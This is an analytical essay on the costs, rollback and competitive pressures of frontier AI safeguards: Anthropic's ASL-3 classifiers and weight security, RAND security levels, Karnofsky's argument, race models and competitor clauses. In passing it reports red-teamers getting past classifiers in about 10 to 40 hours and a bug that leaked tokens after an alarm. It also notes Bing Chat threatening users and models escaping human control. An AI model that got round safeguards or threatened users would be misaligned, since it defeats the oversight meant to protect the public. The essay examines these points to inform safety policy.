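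The list of approved software causes a similar nuisance, because it blocks useful new tools as well as malware. Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing sensitive code. Some changes now need extra reviews, every change carries a cryptographic signature, and named teams are responsible for the most important parts. The company uses Claude to help with routine reviews and says these measures have not significantly slowed its engineers. It gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because many other security-conscious companies already use such controls.

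Limits on the speed of outgoing data make a model's weights slower to steal. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about how to protect them. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief would need more than two days to copy them out at 10 megabytes per second, and more than three weeks at one megabyte per second. An engineer with a good reason to move a file of that size faces the same delay unless somebody grants an exception.

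Exceptions save time but leave gaps in protection. When Anthropic launched ASL-3, it listed "exceptions and bypasses" as something it still had to reduce, and its limits on data flow were still preliminary. Setting those limits had already required Anthropic to find out where all its data was going, which unexpectedly made it better at detecting intruders.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such limits are worthwhile. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would do nothing to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting staff use the weights through restricted software that prevents copying.

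### Staff time and the work it displaces

Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security. By May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, including people in related roles. Not all of this staffing is due to ASL-3, since any company of Anthropic's size needs people to protect its customers' data and its own secrets.

Classifiers take up staff time in more parts of the company. The 2025 paper lists more than 40 authors, and more work followed once they had a classifier that performed well in tests. Karnofsky describes that work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Engineers built the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and had to revise those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff handled complaints about false positives and decided on requests for exemptions. The company also had to make sure that partners who offer Claude on their own platforms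 ran the same checks. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

Small mistakes in this work can undo the protection. During the 2025 tests, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier raised an alarm, which made it look as if one attacker had beaten the system completely. Cunningham and colleagues report that such bugs can work as well as a jailbreak, so a company needs to test the whole system repeatedly, not just the classifier.

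The hardest cost to measure is the safety work that people would otherwise have done. Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few weapons topics deserved all the energy it got. A company might do better with moderate protection across a wider range of topics. Anthropic also put much effort into protecting the weights, especially into limiting outgoing data. He fears that it neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that make a company safer against all kinds of intruders.

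His account also suggests that some of the effort went beyond what the standard required. Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such insiders, which matches Anthropic's published standard. Karnofsky believes the company probably meets this narrower requirement even without the limits on outgoing data, though he still calls those limits "a pretty good bet".

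This is the opinion of one insider who had campaigned for a year to change the policy he was criticising. But he also believes that without the pressure of its framework, Anthropic would never have become so resistant to jailbreaks and would have expanded its security staff more slowly. Some of the effort spent on the protections would therefore not have gone into safety otherwise, so it wasn't all taken from better projects.

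### From reasonable costs to impossible ones

In February 2026, after nine months of running ASL-3, Anthropic concluded that it had been able to introduce the protections on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It did not publish accounts, but the available figures are consistent with that conclusion. The classifiers by then needed little computing power and blocked about one request in 2,000, and the share of staff working in security was at the bottom of the expected range. The main exception is the burden on users whose harmless requests are blocked, which does not appear in the company's budget.

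The same announcement warned that stronger protections might be impossible for one company to introduce alone, and cited RAND's work on security. RAND describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

- **SL1** stops amateurs.
- **SL2** stops most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **SL3** stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4** stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed hacking groups.
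- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

ASL-3 is meant to protect against roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, except for insiders who can access the weights. Companies don't say publicly which RAND level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

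The burden rises steeply at SL4 and SL5. To reach SL4, a company has to simplify its systems enough for staff to inspect everything an attacker might use, often by hand. RAND says this takes "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the lower levels. The security team must be able to overrule other departments, and preventing leaks comes before the company's other goals. At SL5, the weights stay on a network isolated from the outside world unless customers are using the model. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

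The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the measures that would do the most damage to productivity and collaboration. They largely agreed on what security levels SL1 and SL2 should include. For SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no measures would seriously hinder a top state. A manager who wants to reject a disputed measure can easily find a respected expert who considers it unnecessary.

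Karnofsky thinks a company could reach this level of protection within two years only by pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic has instead set a goal of exploring unconventional approaches to security. It reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that by April 2026 it had chosen two such "moonshot" research projects and started work on them.

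*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 in more detail. It is a first draft of the requirements from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading developers. The requirements are designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Anything that handles the weights directly would sit in a sealed part of an already isolated network, and each sealed part would have to fit inside a single facility. Staff would need the highest of five levels of vetting to enter unescorted, and a second person would have to be present.

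Under these rules, large amounts of data could leave a sealed area only on encrypted drives that somebody carries out. Developers might have to stop training a single model across distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative in which the sites would work separately and exchange drives once a day. They list this among the draft's main open questions and ask for better ideas.

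Isolation would be easier for a company that earned less of its money from customers. The draft is mainly intended for developers close to automating their own AI research, whose models may be worth more for internal use than for sale. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding that they need it. But secure buildings and specialised chips take years to prepare, so a company would have to start paying for them long before it knew whether its models needed SL5.

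## The argument that costly, unproved protections undermine themselves

Holden Karnofsky thinks that requirements as demanding as SL5 can do less for safety than more modest ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains why, after watching Anthropic try to prepare for the levels above ASL-3, he came to think the old rules were hindering the company's safety work.

### Risk reduction per unit of business pain

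Karnofsky judges a protection by how much risk it removes for the trouble it causes. Suppose a company can adopt either one measure that removes 10% of a risk and delays every product by six months, or five small measures that together remove 8% and delay nothing. By his standard, the five small measures are better, although the large one looks more serious. He writes that he does not value business goals for their own sake, but he thinks a company that gave them almost no weight would stop being competitive, and other developers would not copy its practices.

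He expects three harms when a safety framework requires a lot of work or money for a modest gain. One is that the people who care most about safety do much of the work the framework creates, which leaves them less time for what they would otherwise have prioritized. For example, he worries that Anthropic concentrated on outgoing data and neglected ordinary security, though nobody can observe what the same staff would have achieved without the rule.

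Another harm is that people who find a rule unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. For example, an engineer who sees no point in a limit on outgoing data could set it at the level the policy requires and then approve every request for an exception. Karnofsky describes no such case at Anthropic, but the staff's disagreement about what ASL-3 security meant made one possible.

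The last harm is a backlash against safety work in general. It matters most for rollback, because the other two harms can weaken a protection without anyone removing it, but it is also the harm for which Karnofsky offers the least evidence. The backlash to his own post came instead from readers who thought Anthropic had given up too much. Most of them were already worried about AI, so their reaction is a poor guide to how customers or politicians respond to a burdensome safeguard.

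Karnofsky allows that things might be different if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power. In the policy discussions he has followed, officials cared a great deal about whether a safety practice was feasible without slowing the industry, and they found it much easier to require what companies already did. A protection that is easy to adopt can therefore spread from one company to its competitors and then into law, but one so burdensome that only one company attempts it is unlikely to spread, and that company is left carrying the burden alone.

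He still thinks companies should set ambitious goals, but ones they can achieve, just as a runner gets a faster time by chasing a personal record than by chasing the world record. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a goal, and Anthropic pursued it without proof that its models were dangerous. The goals for ASL-4 were so far out of reach that the urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

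The standard is hard to use because people disagree about how much risk a protection removes. In a comment on the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that about ten hours of effort would get past any model's safeguards, a trivial delay for somebody building a biological weapon. Another commenter objected that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's strengthened protections did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind the example agreed, but said the team had later got past the biology filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that the flaw had since been fixed. Whether someone considers the filters worthwhile depends on how many attackers they think 40 hours of skilled work would deter.

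### Pressure to find no danger

Karnofsky also describes how a safeguard's drastic consequences can distort the judgement of whether it is needed. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that crossed certain higher thresholds would have needed protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought meant a pause or something close to it. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed them could have badly damaged the company, and with such ambiguous evidence, the declaration would probably have persuaded few outsiders. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to judge that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the protections were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

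If he is right, a costly protection can weaken the evidence that it is needed, because staff have less reason to look for a danger, or to report one, when the required response would hurt the company. This may explain some of the missing proof, in addition to the limits of the tests.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund of GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, accept the point about incentives and add that the old policy's escape clause had a similar defect. The clause let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then have continued without pausing, but it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little to the overall risk, even if it added a lot.

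The commenter aysja drew a different lesson from Karnofsky's account, arguing that if a company struggles to judge its models fairly when the answer could trigger a costly pause, people should doubt its ability to govern itself. Aysja added that dropping the automatic pause would not end the pressure, because the conflict between commercial success and safety will grow as models improve. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, like the ordinary reluctance to admit a mistake, rather than pressure from executives. He did not think that feeling it showed a failure of governance. He also denied that a stricter commitment is necessarily less reckless than a flexible one.

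His reply answers the charge that executives pressured the assessors, but it does not show that the assessments are now free of pressure. Removing an automatic pause takes away the largest penalty for an unwelcome finding, but a developer that finds a serious danger still has to explain to customers and investors why it is selling the model. Anthropic's later decisions are consistent with either view. It has kept placing its models below the CB-2 threshold, though it admitted in June 2026 that the judgement had become much less clear. A fairer test would give independent assessors the same evidence and see whether they put models above a threshold more often than the company's own staff do.

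### Would anyone believe a pause?

A developer that can't prove a danger might hope to persuade others by making a visible sacrifice. If it stopped work on a profitable model, governments might conclude that the danger was real. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted wider action.

Karnofsky thinks that, under present conditions, a developer that paused without persuasive evidence would look deluded, and that most people would accuse it of raising a false alarm. Its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks people listen more to a company that is winning, and that a proposal to stop racing would sound like an excuse from one that had fallen behind. He does not rule out a future pause, and has written a private document about the circumstances that might justify one.

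The disagreement is about what a sacrifice can prove. A pause would show that a company believed its own warning, since few companies would give up so much revenue over a danger they didn't believe in, but it would not show that the warning was correct. Evidence of sincerity might be enough for governments that already suspected a danger, but those that thought the company's fears were unfounded would need test results, which a developer in the zone of ambiguity does not have.

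Everyday protections can produce a milder version of the same problem. Almost every request that a weapons classifier blocks is harmless, so a biologist whose work triggers it sees repeated false alarms and never sees the rare attack it stops. After enough false alarms, the biologist may also discount the developer's next warning.

### The case for acting before there is proof

The case against waiting starts from the same shortage of evidence. Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers can go wrong by acting early or by waiting. Early measures may be useless or harmful, and can become entrenched. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier, starker argument against waiting, in which a sudden leap in AI ability could "make mitigation impossible" for those who had waited.

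Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive and that some may turn out to be unnecessary, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. DeepMind does postpone work on some risks until it knows more about the abilities behind them, because protections are much easier to design by then. It can do this because it expects AI to improve without large sudden jumps, leaving time to respond. Waiting is much more dangerous if there is no clear evidence of a risk until it causes harm.

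A high standard of proof can also keep the evidence from being produced. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that what policymakers know about AI is biased in ways that hide some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study the effects that are easiest to measure. A technology can also work well for a long time before it fails badly. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

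Companies may even avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns businesses about internal messages, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's note about a defect in court. Karnofsky noticed a similar problem at Anthropic, that people have a reason not to conclude something is dangerous when that conclusion brings a heavy penalty. He wanted to remove the penalty, which the company had imposed on itself, while Casper and colleagues want laws that require developers to assess and document risks, so that developers also face a penalty for keeping quiet.

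The two sides are closer on costly restrictions than they first appear. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first type, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is the second. They grant that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a ban. But they think it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because these usually cost much less and produce the missing evidence.

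They were writing about government regulation, but the distinction is also useful for a developer's own protections. A classifier that refuses biology questions restricts use, like a ban on an ingredient, while risk assessments and incident reports provide information, like labels. Someone could accept everything Casper and colleagues say and still agree with Karnofsky that a costly, unproved restriction needs a careful comparison of costs and benefits. His argument would be much harder to use against a low-cost measure meant to find out whether the restriction is needed.

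Another difficulty with Karnofsky's standard is that, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many harms from AI fall on people outside the company that built it, so the company may have too little reason to prevent them. The company bears all the harm a protection does to its business but might suffer only a small part of a disaster. Karnofsky means the standard to cover risk to everyone, but a manager under pressure to meet a sales target could easily apply it only to the company's own risks, and would then reject protections that are well justified by their benefit to society.

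### Does the argument serve the people who make it?

Some critics think the argument is too convenient for a company that profits from selling AI. One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that readers could reply at such length without mentioning money. The commenter wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stood to become a billionaire when the company went public, and that Karnofsky did too, through his marriage.

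Casper and colleagues give historical reasons to be suspicious of demands for more evidence before acting. Industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain and climate change cast doubt on the risks and said there was not yet enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest in AI. A prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta.

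Karnofsky's case differs from that of the tobacco companies, which denied a danger. He believes AI could be extremely dangerous, helped design rules that take effect before proof arrives, and supports a policy that keeps ASL-3 in place. The strict rules were also good for business while they cost little. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company, and he thinks this impression won the employees acceptance among people worried about AI. A financial interest could therefore explain the strict promises of 2023 as well as the looser ones of 2026.

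Karnofsky's conflict of interest weakens some of his evidence, though it does not make his argument wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much pressure its assessors felt or what its security staff would otherwise have done, so readers have to take his word for both. He himself wants outside reviewers of the company's risk reports to have no equity in Anthropic and no other tie that might look like a conflict.

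Another objection is that predicting a rollback makes one easier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), warns that when a company known for caution calls cooperation impossible, others become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He also sees a use for the public anger that Karnofsky regrets. No court enforces a voluntary commitment, so fear of an outcry is what deters a company from breaking it. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

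Karnofsky answers that the old commitments did not restrain anyone in the way people imagined. A company with little interest in safety would abandon such a promise as soon as it became burdensome, and everyone who had supported the idea would lose credibility. Dropping the policy at the last moment would teach other developers that they can scrap commitments when they become inconvenient, so he thought it better to revise it early and explain why. He also wants people to judge each change on its merits, since a company that expects outrage at any revision will hesitate to correct its mistakes.

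The answer is convincing for promises a company could never have kept. Habryka, one of the fiercest critics, agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wants the company held to account for making the promise. The answer is less convincing for a protection that a company can afford but finds annoying. The expectation of an outcry might be enough to keep such a protection in place, and a respected insider who describes removal as realistic could make the outcry smaller.

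Critics also dispute the political conditions that Karnofsky takes as given. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, I.M.J. McInnis wrote that political will depends partly on what developers tell the public, and that Amodei could help create it by calling a pause possible and desirable. Williams and Freund make a milder version of the point, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

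Karnofsky agrees that safety cannot be left to the companies, and thinks the new policy is more honest with regulators about this than the old one was. He also told aysja that he does not think a race is inevitable and that Anthropic may be able to make one less likely. Other commenters pointed out that the company had supported regulation, funded political groups that favour it and opposed a ban on state AI laws. These replies show that Anthropic has tried to change its political environment, but not that it has tried as hard as it could. The less it has tried, the weaker its case for treating public indifference as fixed.

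### Is the problem the cost or the missing proof?

A costly protection might come under pressure whether or not anyone had proved the need for it. Suppose a protection would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year if a danger is real, and a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. The protection is then worth $50 million a year, and proof of the danger would raise that to $100 million. A developer that weighs all harm equally would keep the protection without proof if it cost $30 million a year, and would drop it even with proof if it cost $120 million. Proof changes the decision only when the cost is between $50 million and $100 million.

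A less public-spirited developer might suffer only a tenth of the harm itself and ignore the rest. The protection would then be worth $5 million to it without proof and $10 million with proof. The protection costs $30 million, so the developer would drop it either way. Cost alone explains this rollback, because better evidence about the danger would not have prevented it.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes a developer that makes reasoned trade-offs under time pressure from one that acts because staff, regulators or the public are pushing it. The first picks whatever adds the most safety for the cost. The second also considers whether a measure is easy to explain, who supports it and whether outsiders can check it. In a company of the second kind, a lack of proof can itself make a measure harder to defend. A $30 million protection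 may be well worth having, yet lose an internal argument because its defenders can cite only a probability while its opponents can list lost customers.

The two kinds of pressure probably come from different people. A scientist whose question is blocked loses the same amount of time whether or not the danger has been demonstrated, so customer complaints should depend mostly on how much the safeguard disrupts their work. Clear experimental evidence of the danger would make it much easier for employees to answer those complaints or persuade a busy engineering team to maintain the classifier.

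Comparing protections that are about equally burdensome but differ in the evidence behind them would help show whether burden alone explains why they are relaxed or whether lack of proof also matters. OpenAI's measures of summer 2026 nearly allow this comparison, since some were responses to a real incident and others to a suspected ability, though the two sets overlapped. If the precautionary measures were dropped first despite being no more burdensome, lack of proof would appear to add to the pressure to relax them. If both sets lasted equally long, burden would be the better explanation.

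Another approach is to follow one protection while its burden or the evidence for it changes. The computing needed for Anthropic's classifiers fell sharply while the danger remained unproved, and the company kept ASL-3. It also kept ASL-3 after the trial with 153 novices, although anyone who wanted to remove the protections could have cited the trial's main result. So a lack of proof is not enough to make a company drop a protection whose burden it finds acceptable, at least if its leaders take the danger seriously. Nobody has yet observed the reverse case, in which strong evidence of danger emerges while the burden stays the same. If complaints and requests for exemptions then fell, that would be good evidence that uncertainty about the danger had been causing some of them.

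Part of the cost of the most expensive protections comes from adopting them alone, which a company may have to do while the danger is unproved. Karnofsky opposes a pause by Anthropic alone, but says it might be a good idea if the rest of the industry would behave similarly or if it moved the world towards safer policies. If the evidence were strong enough to convince governments, they could require a protection of every developer, and a company that adopted it would have much less reason to fear losing customers to a rival without it.

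## How rivals change the calculation

A developer can decide whether to keep a protection by comparing the harm it prevents with what it costs. The protection is worth keeping if

p × e × H ≥ c

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, and H is the dollar value the developer puts on the harm it would do in a year if nothing stopped it. The safeguard prevents a share e of that harm and costs c dollars a year, including computing, staff time and lost sales.

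### One protection before and after a rival's launch

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance its model is dangerous. If it is, it would cause $2 billion of harm a year, and a protection that costs $100 million a year would prevent 80% of that harm. The protection is worth 10% × 80% × $2 billion, or $160 million a year, so the developer keeps it.

Then a rival releases an equally capable model without the protection. Some customers tired of blocked requests switch, and the lost sales raise the cost of the protection to $150 million. Some would-be attackers switch too, and the protection can't stop them from using the other model, so it now prevents only 40% of the harm and is worth $80 million. The developer drops it, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

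The rival has changed both sides of the condition, and the table separates the two effects.

| Who switches to the rival | Share of harm prevented | Value of the protection | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | $160 million | $100 million | Keep |
| Customers only | 80% | $160 million | $150 million | Keep |
| Attackers only | 40% | $80 million | $100 million | Drop |
| Both | 40% | $80 million | $150 million | Drop |

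With these figures, the developer would drop the protection if it lost attackers to rivals, but not if it lost only customers. Other figures would give different results, but the example shows that a developer can have a reason to drop a protection even if it never loses a sale.

The rival also raises the minimum chance of danger needed to justify the protection, from 6.25% before the launch to 18.75% afterwards. Developers in the zone of ambiguity can't measure the danger precisely enough to tell whether the chance reaches 18.75%, so they may be unable to justify a precaution that was easy to justify a few months earlier.

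### What the condition leaves out

When attackers can switch to a rival's model, the value of a developer's protection depends on which harm the developer counts. The protection achieves less for a developer that cares about the whole world, because a terrorist who can't use its model will use the rival's. A developer that cares only about lawsuits and headlines counts only the harm done with its own model, and attackers could return to that model if it dropped the protection. For this developer, the protection still prevents 80% of the harm that matters. If it also valued that harm at $2 billion, it would keep the protection, which would be worth $160 million to it and cost $150 million. In practice, a selfish developer would probably value the harm much lower.

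The condition also treats a 10% chance of losing $2 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $200 million. That is reasonable when a company can absorb the loss, but not when the harm is irreversible. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, just as they pay more for fire insurance than they get back on average.

Developers can also make a safeguard less expensive instead of dropping it. After the rival's launch, the developer in the example could keep the protection if it cut the cost to $80 million. Better classifiers might achieve this, as might exemptions for the customers most likely to leave.

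Finally, the rival's experience is evidence about the danger. A developer with a working protection learns little from its own year without a serious incident, but it can learn more by watching a rival that lacks the protection. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a real danger would give an unprotected model a 50% chance of causing a serious incident within a year. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the rival would have an incident in 50 of those. The danger would also be real in 50 of the 950 cases without an incident, so if the rival has no incident that year, the developer should lower its estimate to about 5%. If the rival has an incident, the estimate rises to nearly 100%. The protection is then worth $800 million a year, and the developer should bring it back at once.

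This evidence is better than the developer's own year without a known incident, particularly if attackers have moved to the rival, but it is incomplete. An incident becomes known only if someone notices it and traces it to the model. An attacker who needs two years to build a weapon will also cause no incident in the first year.

### Models of a race

The condition describes one developer reacting to one launch, but the rival also reacts, and each company tries to anticipate the others. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide.

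*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known early model of an AI race. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. All the teams share one level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

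Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.2. It would accept the resulting disaster risk of about 80%, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore can't go above a safety level of 0.3 without letting the other team win, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the other team no longer gains by taking such a risk, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

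Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger of a race, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities, and even about their own.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI.

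The model's main result is that when a fixed total of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger proportion of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, the race continues even though the firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

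Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number. Below that number, extra resources also make AGI safer when it comes, because firms spend enough of them on safety. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. A wealthy developer with few competitors might therefore take precautions that it would give up in a crowded market.

In one respect the model contradicts Karnofsky, who expects some rivals to treat a developer's slowdown as an opportunity. According to UChicago News, the model implies that if one firm convincingly commits to safer, slower work, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to keep up with and can spend more on safety themselves. All of them may end up better off. The disagreement probably depends on what the competitors believe. Firms that fear a catastrophe will welcome the chance to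 slow down, while one that thinks the danger is imaginary sees nothing to gain from safety and may speed up. Both kinds of firm can exist in the same market while the danger is unproved.

The commitment also has to be convincing, which means the developer must be unable to abandon it quietly, or at least have a lot to lose by doing so. A company that can rewrite its own safety framework would struggle to meet that standard.

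The two models fit some protections better than others. Both describe a race in which being first brings an enormous reward and safety measures slow developers down. That fits a pause well, as it does SL5 security, which could delay a company's research for years. It partly fits OpenAI's internal monitoring, which uses computing that researchers could have used. It is a poor fit for a weapons classifier that adds less than 1% to computing and does not slow training. A classifier mainly burdens customers, who can switch developers every month, with no final winner. Both models are also theoretical. They show what would follow if firms behaved as assumed, and nobody has used them to measure how much safety is lost because of the present number of developers.

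Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms launch products, which is closer to the everyday market. They compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. Competing firms may launch too early if being first brings an advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But they may also launch too late, because each would rather wait and learn from what happens to the others. Competition can therefore make a developer more cautious. The developer in the earlier example gets the same free information by watching what happens to a rival with no protection.

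### Clauses that let a developer match its rivals

Some developers have written the reasoning about attackers into their policies as a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its protections if a rival offers similar capability with weaker ones. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six mentioned or implied a comparison with rivals: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

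The clauses became broader as competition increased. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it adopted the broader clause that Williams and Freund later criticised, which applied even if a rival was only about to pass a capability threshold. Anthropic could then lower its own protections "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The May 2025 version of its framework kept that wording, but the company has since rewritten the framework.

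In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The first version, from 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is.

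Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower version, under which it may adjust the security of a model whose abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. The reasoning is that a thief has little need to steal a well-guarded model if an equally good one is easier to get.

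Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this rule might place two equally dangerous models below the threshold, since an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule.

All these provisions concern the benefit of a protection, which is e in the condition. None of the frameworks openly mentions the cost of losing customers, although Williams and colleagues think companies may also be considering it. A developer that wanted to drop a protection for commercial reasons could therefore present the decision as one about risk.

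### Why matching a rival can raise total risk

To use a competitor clause properly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that lowering its own protections would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of this.

A rival's model is harder to judge than one's own, and Anthropic could not decide whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. The rival's published results may be exaggerated for marketing. Its safeguards are also hard to judge, because companies keep many of them secret. An outsider can see a classifier block a question but not the monitoring that leads to a banned account a week later. A developer that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards will wrongly conclude that it can lower its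 own safeguards.

Even with perfect information, lowering a protection against misuse adds risk unless attackers know that the rival's model is dangerous, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot and never find the less guarded one. Someone with access to both could use one for what it does best and the other for what the first refuses to do. In the earlier example, these conditions determine whether the share of harm prevented falls from 80% to 40% or hardly falls at all.

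The reasoning is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm depends on how many people use it. A second such chatbot harms its own users, however many people the first one already harms. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could double the risk, and the two might make each other more dangerous.

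The clause is most convincing when the rival's model has open weights, meaning anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Attackers are likely to hear about such a model, and its developer can't take it back. The EU's code of practice appears to accept a version of this argument, since it seems to let developers compare their security with that of open models. It is less clear about other safeguards. But running a large open model takes equipment and skill, so some attackers would still prefer a product that works in a web browser.

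Small reductions in safeguards can also add up. Suppose six developers each weaken a protection in turn, and each change raises the total risk by 5%, which its developer considers too little to matter. The total risk is then 34% higher. If each developer then cites the others' new standards to justify another such change, the risk is about 80% higher than at the start, although no single decision looked reckless.

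OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival partly addresses this. Two developers with that rule could not keep undercutting each other, because each must stay more protective than the other. But if a third developer with no such rule dropped all its protections, the other two could then drop most of theirs. Williams and colleagues argue that comparisons with competitors let the least responsible developer set the standard for everyone. They add that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

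They also see a legal danger for a developer that adopts a protection and later weakens it to match a rival, because it can't easily tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable. They compare AI developers to the owners of several asbestos mines where the same man worked. Each owner could argue that the other mines would have made him ill anyway, but some courts would hold all the owners liable. A developer in such a jurisdiction has a selfish reason to keep its protection even when attackers have an alternative.

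The brief mostly identifies ways the reasoning could fail and cites no case in which a developer used its clause, so it can't show how much risk these clauses have added. Its strongest point is that the evidence a clause requires is even harder to get than evidence that a developer's own protection is needed. A company that followed OpenAI's wording strictly might never be able to use the clause.

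### A precaution that a competitor did not copy

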